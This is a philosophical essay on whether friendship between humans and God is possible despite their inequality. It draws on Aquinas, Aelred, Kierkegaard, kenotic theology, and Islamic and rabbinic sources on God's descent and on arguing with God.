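Aquinas takes up this point in the article that follows his argument in the *Summa*, and again at the start of *On Charity*. He is arguing against Peter Lombard, a twelfth-century theologian whose *Sentences* was the standard textbook of medieval theology. Lombard thought that God gives people faith and hope as habits, lasting dispositions from which they act, but that charity was too excellent to be a habit. He concluded that charity is the Holy Spirit himself, dwelling in the mind and moving it to love without any habit in between. He did not mean that a person's act of loving is the Holy Spirit, a view Aquinas calls ridiculous.

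Lombard's view is an appealing answer to the disparity problem, because if the love in me is God, my love for him is as great as his love for me. Aquinas thinks Lombard's view makes charity worse. To love, he argues, is to will something, and a voluntary act has to start inside the person who does it. If I throw a stone into the air, its rise is not natural to it, because the movement comes from me. Not even God could make the rise natural while it came only from outside, since that would be a contradiction. In the same way, if the Holy Spirit moved the will entirely from outside, the resulting act would not be voluntary, and so it would not be love.

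Treating the will as God's instrument does not help either, because a will that loved in that way could earn no merit. An axe cuts only as the woodsman moves it, and it has no power to cut or not to cut. Lombard's defender must then say either that the act of charity is not voluntary, which is impossible, or that it is voluntary because it lies within natural human powers, which Aquinas regards as heresy.

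Aquinas argues that God adds a created disposition to the will, which lets a person love God as readily as people act on their other virtues. Without it, acts of charity would be less perfect than natural acts and would be neither easy nor pleasant, yet no other virtue is exercised with so much pleasure. The Holy Spirit still moves the person to love, as God moves everything, but does so through an inclination that has become the person's own. One objector argues that charity must have infinite power, because it brings the dead soul to life. Aquinas replies by comparing charity to the soul of Lazarus, whom Jesus raised from the dead. Lazarus lived again because his soul was restored to him, but the soul did not perform the miracle.

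If charity is friendship, the human will must take an active part in it, because friendship needs an act of love from each side. If the Holy Spirit produced the love without the will's own activity, only God would be loving.

One could object that a disposition God implants is like a love potion, which also works from the inside and feels pleasant, yet nobody thinks its victim has made a friend. Aquinas has two replies. The first is that the will keeps its power to act or not to act, and a person who has charity can lose it through a single mortal sin, a grave sin that breaks the bond with God. The second is that God gave every creature its natural inclinations, so an inclination is not alien to a person merely because it comes from God. The second reply will persuade only someone who already believes in a creator. The first does not depend on that belief, and it does distinguish charity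 from a potion, but only by showing that people can refuse God's friendship by themselves, not that they can start it by themselves.

Aquinas accepts this consequence. According to *Treatise on Charity*, he holds that the Holy Spirit decides how much charity each person receives, regardless of their natural virtues. The notes compare the gift to a king who deigns to treat a peasant as a friend, except that a king can change only the peasant's status, not his heart. Aquinas says human friendship follows virtue, since good people are drawn to others like themselves, but friendship with God comes before the virtues that lead to happiness with him. In *Jubilees* and the *Damascus Document*, Abraham receives the title of friend after proving himself. For Aquinas, the friendship has to come first because without it nobody could do what it requires.

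### Wishing good to a God who has everything

Friends wish each other good, but God already has every good there is. *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* works through the difficulty using an imaginary believer named Catherine. God's goodwill towards her is easy to understand, because he gives her things she lacks. But God lacks nothing that she could wish for him, so it is hard to see what her goodwill towards him could be.

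The solution comes from Aquinas's account of love. Love takes the form of desire when the good is missing and of delight when it is present. A woman can want her sick friend to recover, and she can also be glad that her friend is well. Catherine's goodwill towards God is entirely delight. She rejoices in his goodness, and because this joy depends on God's state and not her own, it can last through her suffering. This distinguishes her love from the love of wine, since someone who loves wine takes no pleasure in the thought of an excellent cellar he will never be allowed to enter.

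Aquinas thinks a person may want their own happiness, which for him consists in seeing God, but that wanting it is not yet charity. A tyrant loves the good of his city in order to possess it, and so he loves himself more than the city. A good citizen loves the same good in order to preserve and defend it, even at the risk of his life. Similarly, wicked people would like to have the happiness of heaven. A person with charity loves that happiness for its own sake, wants it to last and spread, and wants nothing to act against it.

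One way Catherine can wish for something that has not happened yet is by wanting good things for other people whom God loves. If she loves him, she also loves those who belong to him, and many of them are in need. She can want them to have what they lack and help provide it, for example by giving them food, which God does not need.

The answer meets Aristotle's requirement of goodwill, but it is less clear whether it meets his other demands on unequal friends. He expects each side to give what it owes, and Catherine's joy adds nothing to God. Human goodwill also involves a readiness to help if things go badly, and nothing can go badly for God. Her care for other people fills part of this gap, since it demands something of her and she might fail in it. But it helps them rather than God, who might care about it very much, as parents care how others treat their children, without being any better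 off.

### Room for sinners, and for one's mother

Adams tells a story about a friend who briefly attended a church school. When her teacher asked which children loved Jesus with their whole heart, she was the only one who didn't raise a hand. She explained that she loved her mother with part of her heart. The school sent her to a priest, who told her to love her mother "through" Jesus, which made no sense to her.

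Aquinas seems open to the same complaint. He defines charity as friendship with God and says that we love other people with it *propter Deum*, because of God. But he uses wine as his example of something we love only for the sake of something else. If loving my neighbour because of God is like loving wine because of its sweetness, I am not my neighbour's friend. Adams thinks it would be an embarrassing result if Christians stopped having real friendships with human beings as soon as they acquired charity.

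Adams's answer depends on what Christians love in other people when they love them because of God. For Aquinas, a human being is like God in having a mind that can know and will, and so can reach God. Such a mind is also what makes someone human. When I love a woman for what she has of God, I love her for what she essentially is, and so for her own sake. The comparison with a friend's children can be read the same way. I might love a friend's son only because his father wants me to, or because he reminds me of his father. Or, having come to know the father's good qualities, I might find it easier to see them in the son, and then I love the son himself. Adams also points out that, according to Aquinas, people in heaven go on loving each other after they have reached God. If human beings were only a substitute for God, like cheap chocolate for someone who can't get the good kind, they would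 lose their value then.

This leaves room for sinners, because they still have minds and can still reach happiness with God. Adams imagines a Christian who loves a hardened criminal. The Christian does not help the criminal get what she wants, since the criminal's way of life is bad even for herself, but wishes for what would do her good. Adams thinks it is an advantage that this love requires so little, since nobody has to earn it and no human being is outside it.

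Love for a criminal who does not care about God or her would-be benefactor is goodwill more than friendship. In his reply about enemies, Aquinas says that friendship for someone in his own right extends only to a friend, and the criminal does not return the love. Nor is she God's friend, since charity cannot coexist with mortal sin. She could still become one, however, because in a passage Roszak quotes, Aquinas says that all human beings share in the one body of the Church either actually or potentially, and that charity extends to all of them, including enemies.

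The schoolgirl's worry about her mother is harder to settle. Adams says it may be insulting to love someone while treating her character and personality as irrelevant, and a rational nature, which every human being has, doesn't distinguish her mother from anyone else. He replies that charity can also build on closer ties, and that Aquinas wants us to love relatives most in family matters, fellow citizens in politics and fellow soldiers in war. This explains how charity can include loving her mother as a mother, but it doesn't account as well for the particular things the girl loves about her, unless those too are ways of being like God. Adams seems to think they are. He says the girl should have learned that loving Jesus with her whole heart would help her see how godlike, and how lovable, her mother was.

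### Aristotle and the monks

Aquinas took the framework of his argument from Aristotle, but he also inherited a tradition of Christian monastic writing on love and friendship in religious life. Jonathan Kanary (2020), in *Transforming Friendship*, argues that Aquinas developed both in a distinctive way by defining charity as a kind of friendship.

The best-known monastic author on the subject is Aelred of Rievaulx, abbot of a Cistercian monastery in twelfth-century Yorkshire. His dialogue *Spiritual Friendship* starts from the Roman writer Cicero, who defined friendship as agreement about human and divine matters together with goodwill and charity. Aelred adds scripture and finds friendship in the creation of the world. In an extract that *Christian History* printed as *A pure and holy love* (2019), he says God made the first woman from the side of the first man to teach that human beings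 are equal, with "neither superior nor inferior" among them, as is proper to friendship.

Aelred was as firm as Aristotle that equality belongs to friendship, but he was writing about friendship between human beings. According to the foreword to Nathan Lefler's *Theologizing Friendship*, a study of Aelred and Aquinas, Aelred sees friendship as what human relationships become when grace perfects them, while for Aquinas the highest of the virtues is itself friendship with God. But Church Life Journal's *God Is Friendship Itself* says Aelred also thinks that people learn to love as God loves through their friendships with each other, and so can become friends of God. Aquinas starts with friendship for God and derives the love of neighbours from it.

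Aelred's order, from human friendship to friendship with God, is closer to ordinary experience, since most people have friends before they think about God. But it does not explain how the move from one to the other is possible. If friendship has no superior or inferior, practising it with equals will not prepare anyone for friendship with God, who is infinitely superior. Aquinas had to ask how human beings could change, which may be why he needed, besides a theory of friendship, a theory of grace as a disposition in the soul.

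Lefler links the two authors' differences to wider differences between monastic theology and the theology of the schools, where Aquinas taught. The division was not complete, because Aquinas also engages with monastic authors. In *On Charity* he discusses two sayings of Bernard of Clairvaux, the leading Cistercian of Aelred's time. Bernard wrote that we love God and our neighbour by the same law by which the Father and the Son love each other. Aquinas agrees that the law is uncreated, but insists that the love in us is created. Bernard also wrote that the measure of loving God is to love without measure. Aquinas accepts this and uses it to explain why charity, unlike courage or generosity, cannot go to excess.

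### Is a likeness enough?

Bernard's saying also shows how much of the disparity remains. Aristotle's remedy for unequal friendships is that the lower party should love more, but this cannot close the gap since, as Aquinas says, nobody can love God as much as God deserves, even with charity. Aquinas adds that even with charity the soul cannot attain God as perfectly as God enjoys himself, because "no creature is proportionate to God". Charity is a created disposition, which makes the love a person's own but also makes it finite.

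Interpreters explain this equality in different terms. Roszak writes that friendship presupposes an equality of nature, which in friendship with God results from grace. If this means that God and the human friend come to have the same nature in the same way, it goes beyond what Aquinas's own replies support. *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* more carefully describes a "limited and restricted equality". But it also says that Catherine and God become, in a certain analogical sense, "formally and experientially indistinguishable", which is hard to reconcile with the radical difference it draws between their kinds of love a few pages earlier.

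Whether a limited equality is enough depends on why Aristotle thought friends must be equal. If friends have to be near each other in worth, Aquinas's answer fails, because God is still infinitely better than anyone he raises. If they have to be alike in what they love and do, his answer is much stronger, because God knows and loves himself, and a person with charity also knows and loves God, though much less perfectly. Aristotle's text supports both readings. He says that the gods surpass us in all good things, which concerns worth, but his account of what friends do together concerns a common life. Aquinas answers the difficulty about a common life well, but the difficulty about worth only in part.

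Flannery does not think Aquinas refuted Aristotle. He says that for Aquinas too, a man becomes God's friend only by becoming equal to him. Unlike in Aristotle's account, though, the man remains a man.

Aquinas needs to show that human beings can be raised to friendship with God, because one of his own examples suggests otherwise. He says that a stone could rise naturally only if God gave it another nature. If loving God as a friend is as far above human nature as flying is above a stone's, it would seem that God has to give people another nature too, and Aristotle's difficulty about the friend who becomes a god returns. But Aquinas thinks that human beings already have some tendency towards God. They naturally love the highest good as the source of their existence, though they cannot naturally love it as a happiness that God shares with them. On this view, grace extends a love that people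 already have. *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* goes further and concludes that a person is most fully human when God has deified her. A will that wants God and also wants other things as final goals is divided against itself, so it finds peace only when all its desires lead to God. This conclusion depends on the belief that God made human beings for himself, which Aristotle did not hold.

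Aquinas concedes that a human being as such cannot be God's friend, but adds that God raises some people above their natural condition. Flannery says Aristotle could not have known this, because it comes by revelation. The argument gives someone who does not accept the revelation no reason to think that anyone is God's friend, although it gives him some reason to stop calling the idea a contradiction. Flannery explains the equality that friendship requires by union with Christ, who was both God and man, rather than by the lasting disposition in the soul that Aquinas describes. Aquinas mentions only grace and becoming a child of God in his reply to the disparity problem.

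## Can God come down to the level of a human friend?

In his earlier *Summa contra Gentiles* (Book IV, chapter 54), Aquinas connects friendship with God to Christ's human life and argues that it was fitting for God to become a human being. Christians call this event the Incarnation and believe that the Son, the second person of the Trinity, took on a complete human nature and lived as Jesus of Nazareth. The bishops who met at Chalcedon in 451 defined him as one person in two natures, divine and human, and denied that either nature changes or mixes with the other.

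Aquinas argues that the Incarnation was fitting partly because, as Aristotle held, friendship rests on a certain equality. God therefore became man "to promote familiar friendship", in the words of *Of the Incarnation as part of the Fitness of Things*, an abridged translation of Aquinas's chapter. Aquinas adds that human beings are friends to one another by nature. He is answering critics who thought the Incarnation beneath God's dignity, and he argues only that it was a great help to people on their way to happiness.

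Grace changes the human friend, but the Incarnation leaves the divine and human natures as they are. Aquinas holds that God loses none of his excellence by becoming human, and that the human nature he takes on remains human. But one person now has both natures, so people can meet God as they would meet anyone else.

Aquinas needs both the Incarnation and grace. Many people met Jesus and disliked him, and loving God as a friend still takes charity. But with grace alone, people would have to love someone they could not see, and Aquinas thinks that nothing leads us to love a person so much as experiencing his love for us. He also thinks that the distance between the divine and human natures might have made people despair of ever seeing God if God had not joined them in one person. In chapter 55 he describes Christ as a mediator who shares suffering and death with us and glory with God, and who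 takes away suffering and death to lead people to glory.

Another reply in chapter 55 fits poorly with the idea of friendship. A critic asks why Christ did not stay on earth until the end of the world to teach and govern people in person. Aquinas answers that as long as people saw him in flesh like their own, they would have thought him no better than other men, and that they revered him more after he left. Aristotle holds that friends live together, but on Aquinas's account Christ had to leave because living among people made God look too much like their equal.

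### The king and the maiden

In *The God as Teacher and Saviour*, a chapter of *Philosophical Fragments* (1844), Kierkegaard makes the whole relationship with God depend on God's descent. He published the book under the name Johannes Climacus, an invented humorist. According to *Kierkegaard's Philosophical Fragments* (Evans, 2026), Climacus pretends to invent an alternative to Socrates's view of learning and ends up with something very like Christianity.

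In Climacus's account, Socrates believed that everyone has the truth within them. A teacher only helps the pupil find it, and the two owe each other the same. Climacus supposes instead that the learner lacks the truth through his own fault, and that only a god can give it to him. This god does not need pupils, so only love could move him to teach. Because he loves the learner, he wants the learner to understand him, and Climacus holds that understanding requires equality.

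To illustrate the difficulty, Kierkegaard imagines a king who loves a poor maiden. The courtiers and neighbouring states are too frightened to object to the marriage, but the king worries that she will never be confident enough to forget that he was a king and she a poor girl. If she could not forget, she would have been happier in her cottage with a man of her own rank. If a courtier told the king that he was doing her a favour for which she could never be grateful enough, the king would have him executed for treason against her. It was "harder for him to be her benefactor than to lose her". The king could have a friendship by superiority at once, but he does not want it.

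Unhappy lovers are usually kept apart by something, but the king and the maiden can marry and still never understand each other. Climacus adds that the superior bears all the grief, because only he can see the misunderstanding. Climacus considers three ways to overcome it.

The king could raise her to his own rank. She might be delighted, but Climacus thinks she would be deceived, because a change in her outward circumstances would have enchanted her. He thinks the deception would be even greater if she never suspected it. He compares her to a lily that God has dressed more splendidly than Solomon. If the lily thought God loved it for its clothes, it would droop and no longer dare to lift its head.

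The king could also appear at her cottage in all his splendour, so that she forgot herself in admiration. This might satisfy her, but he wanted her glory, not his own. The danger is greater for a god. Climacus recalls the people who believed that nobody could see God and live, and concludes that love dies if the god stays hidden, but that the god would kill the beloved by showing himself.

The last way is for the king to go down to her. Climacus never finishes the fairy tale, and Evans suggests that he leaves readers to supply the familiar ending, in which the king dresses as a peasant to court the maiden. But a beggar's cloak hangs loosely on a king and gives him away. Even if it fooled her, he would be deceiving the woman he wanted to understand him. The god therefore has to really become a servant. He goes hungry in the desert, suffers thirst and dies, and he cannot throw off this condition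 like a cloak. In a later chapter, *The Case of the Contemporary Disciple*, Kierkegaard has Climacus say that neither king nor god could be content to send even his most trusted man in his place.

### What inequality threatens

Aristotle objected that two parties cannot share a life if the gap between them is too large. The king could share a house and a table with the maiden, but because of his power, neither of them could tell whether she loved him or the palace. Evans makes the same point with cruder cases. The maiden would marry the king if he threatened her with death, and if he dazzled her with balls and dresses, she might love those instead.

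The king therefore has to be someone she could turn down. Evans observes that she would certainly accept a king but might reject a peasant. The god who comes as a servant likewise risks what Climacus calls offence, meaning that people may find the idea of such a god intolerable. Climacus also thinks that sitting at table with God as an equal is more terrible than falling to the ground when mountains tremble at his voice. Peter has a similar reaction in Luke's Gospel, when he begs Jesus to go away from him after a miraculous catch of fish because he is a sinful man.

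Climacus's argument against raising the maiden only partly succeeds against Aquinas. Climacus objects to a change in the beloved's circumstances, whereas charity changes what a person loves. He also believes that the learner must change, since he writes of new wine in old bottles and says that the learner becomes a new creature. His principle that "love does not alter the beloved, it alters itself" therefore cannot mean that the learner stays as he was. Evans thinks Climacus is worried about agency. A god who simply remade the learner would be operating on an object, and the person he loved would in effect no longer exist. Aquinas had a similar reason for denying that the Holy Spirit loves in our place. Climacus and Aquinas both think that the human friend has to take part, and they disagree mainly about what makes this possible.

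Climacus's own solution has two difficulties. A maiden who loves a peasant without ever learning that he is a king has not understood him, but if she does learn it, her old anxiety may return. Evans answers that love is the deepest part of the god's character, so a learner who sees the love has seen what matters most. But the learner can hardly see how great that love is without knowing who has become a servant, so the god cannot keep his identity entirely secret.

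The second difficulty is debt. Unlike Socrates's pupils, who owed him nothing, Climacus's learner owes the god everything, and Climacus says this is what makes an understanding between them so hard to reach. The king wanted above all not to be a benefactor, but the god is the greatest benefactor there could be. Becoming a servant changes how the god lives among his friends but does not reduce what they owe him.

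### Does he keep his power?

Suppose a landowner works in his own fields for the same wage as his labourers, sleeps in the same huts and eats the same bad food. His life is nearly the same as theirs, except that he can leave. On the face of it, Jesus is in the landowner's position. In Matthew's Gospel, he tells his followers at his arrest that he could ask his Father for more than twelve legions of angels.

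The traditional Christian reply is that Christ is equal to us as a man and superior to us as God. Augustine, in a passage quoted in an encyclopaedia article on CCEL, an online library of Christian writings, holds that the Son took on the form of a servant without giving up the form of God. Aquinas holds that people may say God suffered and died, because the one who did so was God, although his divine nature could not suffer. This keeps the doctrine consistent, since the contradictory descriptions are true of Christ in different respects. It helps less with friendship, because people are friends with a person rather than a nature, and this person is also, as God, unable to be hurt.

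Some Christians have therefore argued that the Son gave something up. They call this *kenosis*, Greek for "emptying", after Paul's letter to the Philippians, where Christ "emptied himself, taking the form of a slave". According to the abstract of *'Taking the form of a servant'*, Aquinas and Luther both understand the emptying as a form of self-giving within the Trinity, not as a surrender of divine attributes.

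Gottfried Thomasius, a nineteenth-century German Lutheran, proposed the best-known theory of kenosis. According to Loke's *The Natures, Minds, and Wills of Christ in Christian Philosophy*, he worried that if the Son went on governing the universe while Jesus knew nothing of it, there would seem to be two consciousnesses that never came together as one person. In a passage quoted in Goroncy's *Kenoticism* (2007), Thomasius held that the Son really entered the limits of space, time and human growth "without on that account ceasing to be God". According to the CCEL article, he thought the Son kept the attributes essential to God (absolute power, truth, holiness and love) but gave up omnipotence, omniscience and omnipresence, which he considered merely relative. Frank Weston, an Anglican bishop, describes these relative attributes in *The One Christ* (Project Canterbury) as ones we know only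 from God's outward activity. He says the heart of all kenotic theories is the Son's deliberate act of self-sacrifice.

On this view, God is like a landowner who signs away his estate for as long as he works in the fields. The view comes closest to what Climacus asks for, and Loke lists Evans among its defenders. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy and Christian Theology* observes that people ordinarily define divinity by the attributes Thomasius says the Son gives up, so it is hard to say what makes the Son still divine without them. If he is not divine, the friend who comes down is no longer God. W. F. Gess, another nineteenth-century theologian, accepted that the Son stopped being divine, and Loke answers that this contradicts the Bible's teaching about God. Christians also believe that Christ is still human after his resurrection and knows everything again, so it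 is unclear why he had to give up omniscience to become human.

Loke defends a version of a milder theory, on which the Son kept his powers but did not use them all. When Jesus walks through Samaria and sits down tired, he is relying on the strength of a human body. His knowledge is like that of someone who knows calculus but isn't thinking about it, except that he has chosen to keep most of what he knows out of his awareness. Loke maintains that Jesus was therefore genuinely unaware of the day of his return, as he says in Mark's Gospel. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that theories on which Christ only seemed to lack such powers make the Incarnation look like a "grand deception", which was Climacus's complaint about the beggar's cloak.

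Loke's theory avoids the deception, but in it the Son uses his own omnipotence to keep the limits in place, so he still controls them. I do not think this rules out friendship, any more than the landowner's wealth does. We often think better of a friend who could have stayed away from our troubles and did not. But it does mean that the equality depends on the will of one side, and no labourer has that kind of control.

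The Incarnation does better with two of the other difficulties. In Jesus, God shares everyday human activities, and people can give him things. Jesus asks a Samaritan woman for a drink, and Luke mentions women who supported him out of their own means. However, few people had the chance to share his daily life or give him things in person. Later Christians can give to him only in the sense of Matthew 25, where Jesus counts whatever people do for the hungry and thirsty as done for him.

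### The God who does not eat

For Climacus, the god's hunger shows that he has truly become a servant, but the Qur'an treats Jesus's need for food as evidence that he was not God. Verse 5:75 calls the Messiah, Mary's son, only a messenger and adds that he and his mother both ate food. Ibn Kathir concludes that anyone who needs nourishment is a servant like everyone else. A Christian would reply that Jesus was hungry as a man and not as God. But Muslims deny that one person could be both, since God by definition needs nothing.

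Chapter 112 of the Qur'an says that God neither fathers nor has a father, and that he has no equal. Giving him one is *shirk*, the association of partners with God, which the Qur'an treats as the gravest sin. So in Muslim eyes, Christians have solved the problem of disparity between God and humans by denying that God is unique. Some Muslim mystics came under the same suspicion, notably al-Hallaj, whose critics accused him of believing that God dwells in human beings.

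In the Qur'an, God sends someone else, which Climacus's king refused to do. In 17:94–95, people scoff at the idea of a human messenger, and the reply is that if angels lived on the earth, God would have sent them an angel. Equality matters here too, because people need a teacher of their own kind, but they are equal to the messenger rather than to God. Climacus would object that a deputy cannot show the king's own love. A Muslim could answer that God has not stayed away. In 2:186 he tells Muhammad that he is near and answers those who call on him, and in 50:16 he says that he is nearer to a human being than the jugular vein.

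Muhammad also describes God as moving towards people. In one widely accepted hadith, God comes down every night to the lowest heaven and asks who is calling on him, so that he may answer. In another, God runs to anyone who comes to him walking. Muslim scholars disagree about how to interpret such language. Some say that God's mercy or command comes down, while others affirm the descent without asking how it happens, but neither group says that God has a human body.

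This nearness removes the distance but not the inequality, because God knows what a person whispers to himself, while the person knows of God only what God reveals. Such closeness comforts someone in trouble, but Climacus would hardly call it an understanding between that person and God.

### Ten handbreadths

Jewish writers have rejected the Incarnation on several grounds. In Deuteronomy 4, Moses reminds the Israelites that they saw no form when God spoke to them from the fire, and warns them against making an image. Maimonides, the leading Jewish philosopher of the twelfth century, argued that any body is limited and divisible, and so could not belong to a God who is one and infinitely powerful. He considered anyone who thought God had a body a heretic. His critic Abraham ben David also rejected the idea that God had a body, but protested that greater and better men than Maimonides had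 believed it, misled by what they read in scripture and rabbinic legend.

Nahmanides, a rabbi from Girona, put the objection more bluntly when the king of Aragon had him debate a Christian friar in Barcelona in 1263. By his own account, he told the king that no reasonable mind could accept that the creator of heaven and earth had grown in a woman's womb, been born as a baby and died at his enemies' hands, and that only a lifetime of hearing it from priests could make it seem credible. Climacus would have agreed that the story defies reason, since he thinks nobody could have invented it, but he takes its strangeness as a sign that it came from God.

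Michael Wyschogrod, a twentieth-century Orthodox Jewish theologian, thought that Jews should not base their case against the Incarnation on philosophy. In his view, a free God could have become a man if he had wished, and Jews reject the claim that he did because they do not find it in what God has told them.

The rabbis of the first centuries AD accepted that God lowers himself. Rabbi Yohanan says in the Talmud that wherever scripture mentions God's power, it also mentions his humility. One of his proofs is Isaiah 57:15, where God lives in a high and holy place and also with the crushed and lowly in spirit. In a midrash (a rabbinic retelling) on Exodus, Moses wonders how he could build a house for a God whom the heavens cannot contain. God replies that a few boards will do, and that he will come down and squeeze his presence into one square cubit.

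This humility matters most for friendship in how God speaks. According to another midrash on Exodus, the voice at Sinai reached each of the Israelites, including the old, the young and the small children, according to their strength. The rabbis were responding to a fear like the king's, that his splendour would crush the maiden. In their answer, God adapts what he says to the listener without having to change what he is, and the listener does not have to mistake him for an equal.

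The rabbis of the Talmud debated how far God could descend. In Sukkah 5a, Rabbi Yose says that God's presence never came down to earth and that Moses and Elijah never went up to heaven. The other rabbis object that God came down on Mount Sinai and that Elijah went up in a whirlwind. The answer is that God stopped ten handbreadths, a little under a metre, above the ground, and Moses and Elijah stopped ten handbreadths short of heaven.

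## Can God's friend be commanded, and may he object?

In Christian belief, God came down from heaven in Jesus, who ate and travelled with his disciples and still gave them orders. On the night before his death, in John 15:13–15, he told them that nobody has greater love than someone who lays down his life for his friends, and added, "You are my friends if you do what I command you." In the next verse he stops calling them servants, because a servant does not know what his master is doing, while he has told them everything he heard from his Father.

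Jesus tells his disciples that they are his friends if they do what he commands (John 15:14). People do not usually make obedience a condition of friendship. But in the next verse Jesus contrasts friends with servants, who do not know what their master is doing. He must therefore mean something other than a servant's obedience, unless friends differ from servants only in what they have been told.

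Aquinas thinks a friend's obedience to God is a kind of agreement. According to *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification*, he starts from the idea that friends want the same things. God's commandments tell people what God wants, so someone who loves God as a friend will keep them. In a passage quoted in Daniel Schwartz's *Friendship and the Circumstances of Justice According to Aquinas* (2004), Aquinas says that a servant who moves only when someone else moves him is like a craftsman's tool, which has a part in the work but not in the reason for it. Aristotle had made the same comparison when he denied that a master can be friends with his slave as a slave. On Aquinas's reading, Jesus removes this obstacle to friendship by giving his reasons.

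Knowing the reasons for an order does not give someone a say in it. An officer may explain the plan to his men, but they still have to carry it out. The disciples had not heard everything either, since a chapter later Jesus says that he has more to tell them but they cannot bear it yet. The command he has just given them is to love one another, which they might have wanted to do anyway. It is harder to see how a friend should respond to an order that he does not understand and would never have chosen. Abraham received such an order when God told him to sacrifice his son, though God had earlier let him argue over the fate of Sodom.

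### Sodom and Moriah

In Genesis 18, God asks himself whether he should hide from Abraham what he is about to do. He decides not to, because he has chosen Abraham to teach his descendants to do what is right and just. He tells Abraham that he has heard terrible complaints about the city of Sodom and is going to see whether they are true. Abraham asks whether God would really sweep away the righteous with the wicked, and whether he would spare the city for the sake of fifty righteous people. God says he would. Abraham calls himself dust and ashes, but goes on to ask about forty-five, forty, thirty, twenty and finally ten. God agrees each time, then leaves. The next morning he destroys Sodom after getting Abraham's nephew Lot out.

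Sefaria's *Your Arm’s Too Short to Box With God*, a study sheet in an online library of Jewish texts, traces the Jewish tradition of arguing with God to this scene. In its reading, Abraham dares to speak because God invited him to respond by telling him the plan, and he negotiates as a full partner even though he keeps saying that he is unworthy. The Two Cities' *Why is Abraham called a friend of God?*, a short post on a Christian blog, connects the scene with Augustine's description of friendship as sharing the counsels of the heart. God confides in Abraham as Jesus does in the disciples, and Abraham goes further than they do by answering back.

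The bargaining did not save the city, however. God may have known from the start that Sodom did not have ten righteous people, and nothing in the chapter shows that he ever meant to kill fifty righteous people. But Abraham did get God to agree that a few innocent people can save many guilty ones. He did this by asking whether the judge of all the earth would not act justly. Because both of them accepted that standard, Abraham could argue with God rather than only beg.

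Four chapters later, God tells Abraham to take Isaac, the son he loves, and sacrifice him on a mountain in the land of Moriah. God gives no reason. Abraham gets up early, travels for three days, builds an altar, ties Isaac up and takes the knife before an angel stops him. He never protests. By the standard of John 15:15, which says that a servant does not know what his master is doing, God is treating Abraham as a servant. But the Jewish interpreters on whom James seems to have drawn thought that Abraham had earned the title of friend above all by his willingness to sacrifice Isaac.

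Abraham's silence about Isaac is puzzling because he had argued so hard for strangers. Perhaps he took the news about Sodom as a request for his opinion and the words about Isaac as an order. Or perhaps he was willing to plead for other people but thought that pleading for his son would be asking a favour for himself. Neither explanation is quite enough, because Isaac was another person too, and if it is unjust to kill the righteous along with the wicked, it is hardly better to kill a righteous boy alone.

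The Two Cities takes both scenes as models and says that people who want to be God's friends should both question and obey him. It stresses that Jesus says "what I command you" and not "my commandments", since Abraham was obeying a particular order and not a law. This distinction is too fine, because Jesus speaks of keeping his commandments four verses earlier. The post's better suggestion is that at Moriah Abraham came to have something in common with God, who in Christian belief also gave up his son.

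### What a covenant adds

By the time Abraham argues with God about Sodom, God has made a covenant with him. God has promised him land and descendants, and Abraham must circumcise the males of his household. An owner who has promised nothing can be cruel without breaking his word, but once he has sworn to give something, the other party can complain if he does not give it, however weak that party is. Aristotle accepted part of this when he said that a master could be friends with a slave insofar as the slave is a man, because any man can be a party to an agreement, but he found the idea of gods making contracts absurd.

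Joseph Soloveitchik, the leading thinker of Modern Orthodox Judaism in twentieth-century America, writes in a passage quoted by Sefaria that the covenant rests on free negotiation and "full recognition of the equal rights of both parties". He also describes a paradoxical experience of "equality" with God, and the quotation marks around the word are his. He means equal rights under an agreement, which two parties can have even if one created the other.

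Moses relies on such rights in Exodus 32. While he is on Mount Sinai receiving the law, the Israelites make a golden calf and worship it. God tells Moses to leave him alone so that he can destroy them and make a great nation out of Moses instead. Moses reminds God of his oath to Abraham, Isaac and Jacob. In the Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and debate, Rabbi Elazar explains why this worked (Sefaria, *Berakhot 32a*). In his account, Moses says that an oath sworn by heaven and earth might have ended when they did, but God swore by his own name, which lives for ever, so the oath does too. In another rabbinic version, Moses presents the matter as a debt. Israel has broken ten commandments, but God tested Abraham ten times, and Moses asks him to set one ten against the other.

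A covenant does not by itself make the parties friends. Assyrian kings made treaties with their vassals, and a vassal whose overlord broke a promise had a grievance, but this did not make them friends. In Genesis 9, God makes a covenant after the flood with every living creature, including animals that will never know about it. Human beings who want to hold God to his word have no court to take him to, so they depend on his willingness to listen.

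### Moses takes hold of God

Rabbi Abbahu reads God's words "leave me be" as a sign that Moses had seized God by his clothes, as a man seizes his friend, and said he would not let go until God forgave Israel. Abbahu adds that nobody could say this if it were not written in scripture. The Hebrew word for "friend", *haver*, can also mean just another person, and Christine Hayes, a scholar of the Talmud, translates it as "his fellow". The comparison describes how Moses took hold of God, and we may not learn much about friendship from it.

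The comparison just before this one in the Talmud is more relevant, and it calls the friend *ohev*, the Hebrew word Isaiah uses for Abraham. A king is beating his son savagely while the king's friend sits by, too frightened to speak. The king tells the boy he would have killed him if this friend had not been there. The friend realises that the matter depends on him and gets up to rescue the son.

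Hayes (2020), in *Moses at Sinai*, sorts the rabbinic stories about the golden calf into those in which Moses is God's partner and those in which he is God's adversary. As God's partner, Moses does what God secretly wants. In one story, God proposes that they never both be angry at once, so when God pours hot water, Moses should pour cold. As God's adversary, Moses compares God to a father who opened a perfume shop for his son in a street full of prostitutes and then wanted to kill the boy for visiting one. He also breaks the tablets of the law, as a king's associate might snatch the pen before the king can sign his son's death sentence. In one of these stories, God has no answer and can only say that Moses has argued well.

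If Moses is only a partner, his protest hardly seems an objection, because God hints that he wants to be talked out of something and Moses takes the hint. A real adversary might lose or be ignored. In a story from *Exodus Rabbah*, a collection of rabbinic interpretations, Moses is partly a partner and partly an adversary. God has sworn to destroy anyone who sacrifices to another god and says he cannot take the oath back. Moses points out that under God's own law a man cannot cancel his own vow, but a sage can cancel it for him. He wraps himself in his cloak and sits down like a sage, and God stands before him as a petitioner. Moses asks whether God regrets the vow. God says he does, and Moses releases him.

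Hayes asks her readers whether a God who needs people to save him from his own rules is more troubling than a God who is their enemy. The God who needs people is certainly a more promising friend. One difficulty in the disparity problem is that people have nothing to give God, but here Moses frees God from his own rule, which God cannot do for himself. Moses can do this only because God made the rule and gave him the authority. God may still be grateful, as a man who is locked out may be grateful to the friend he gave a spare key.

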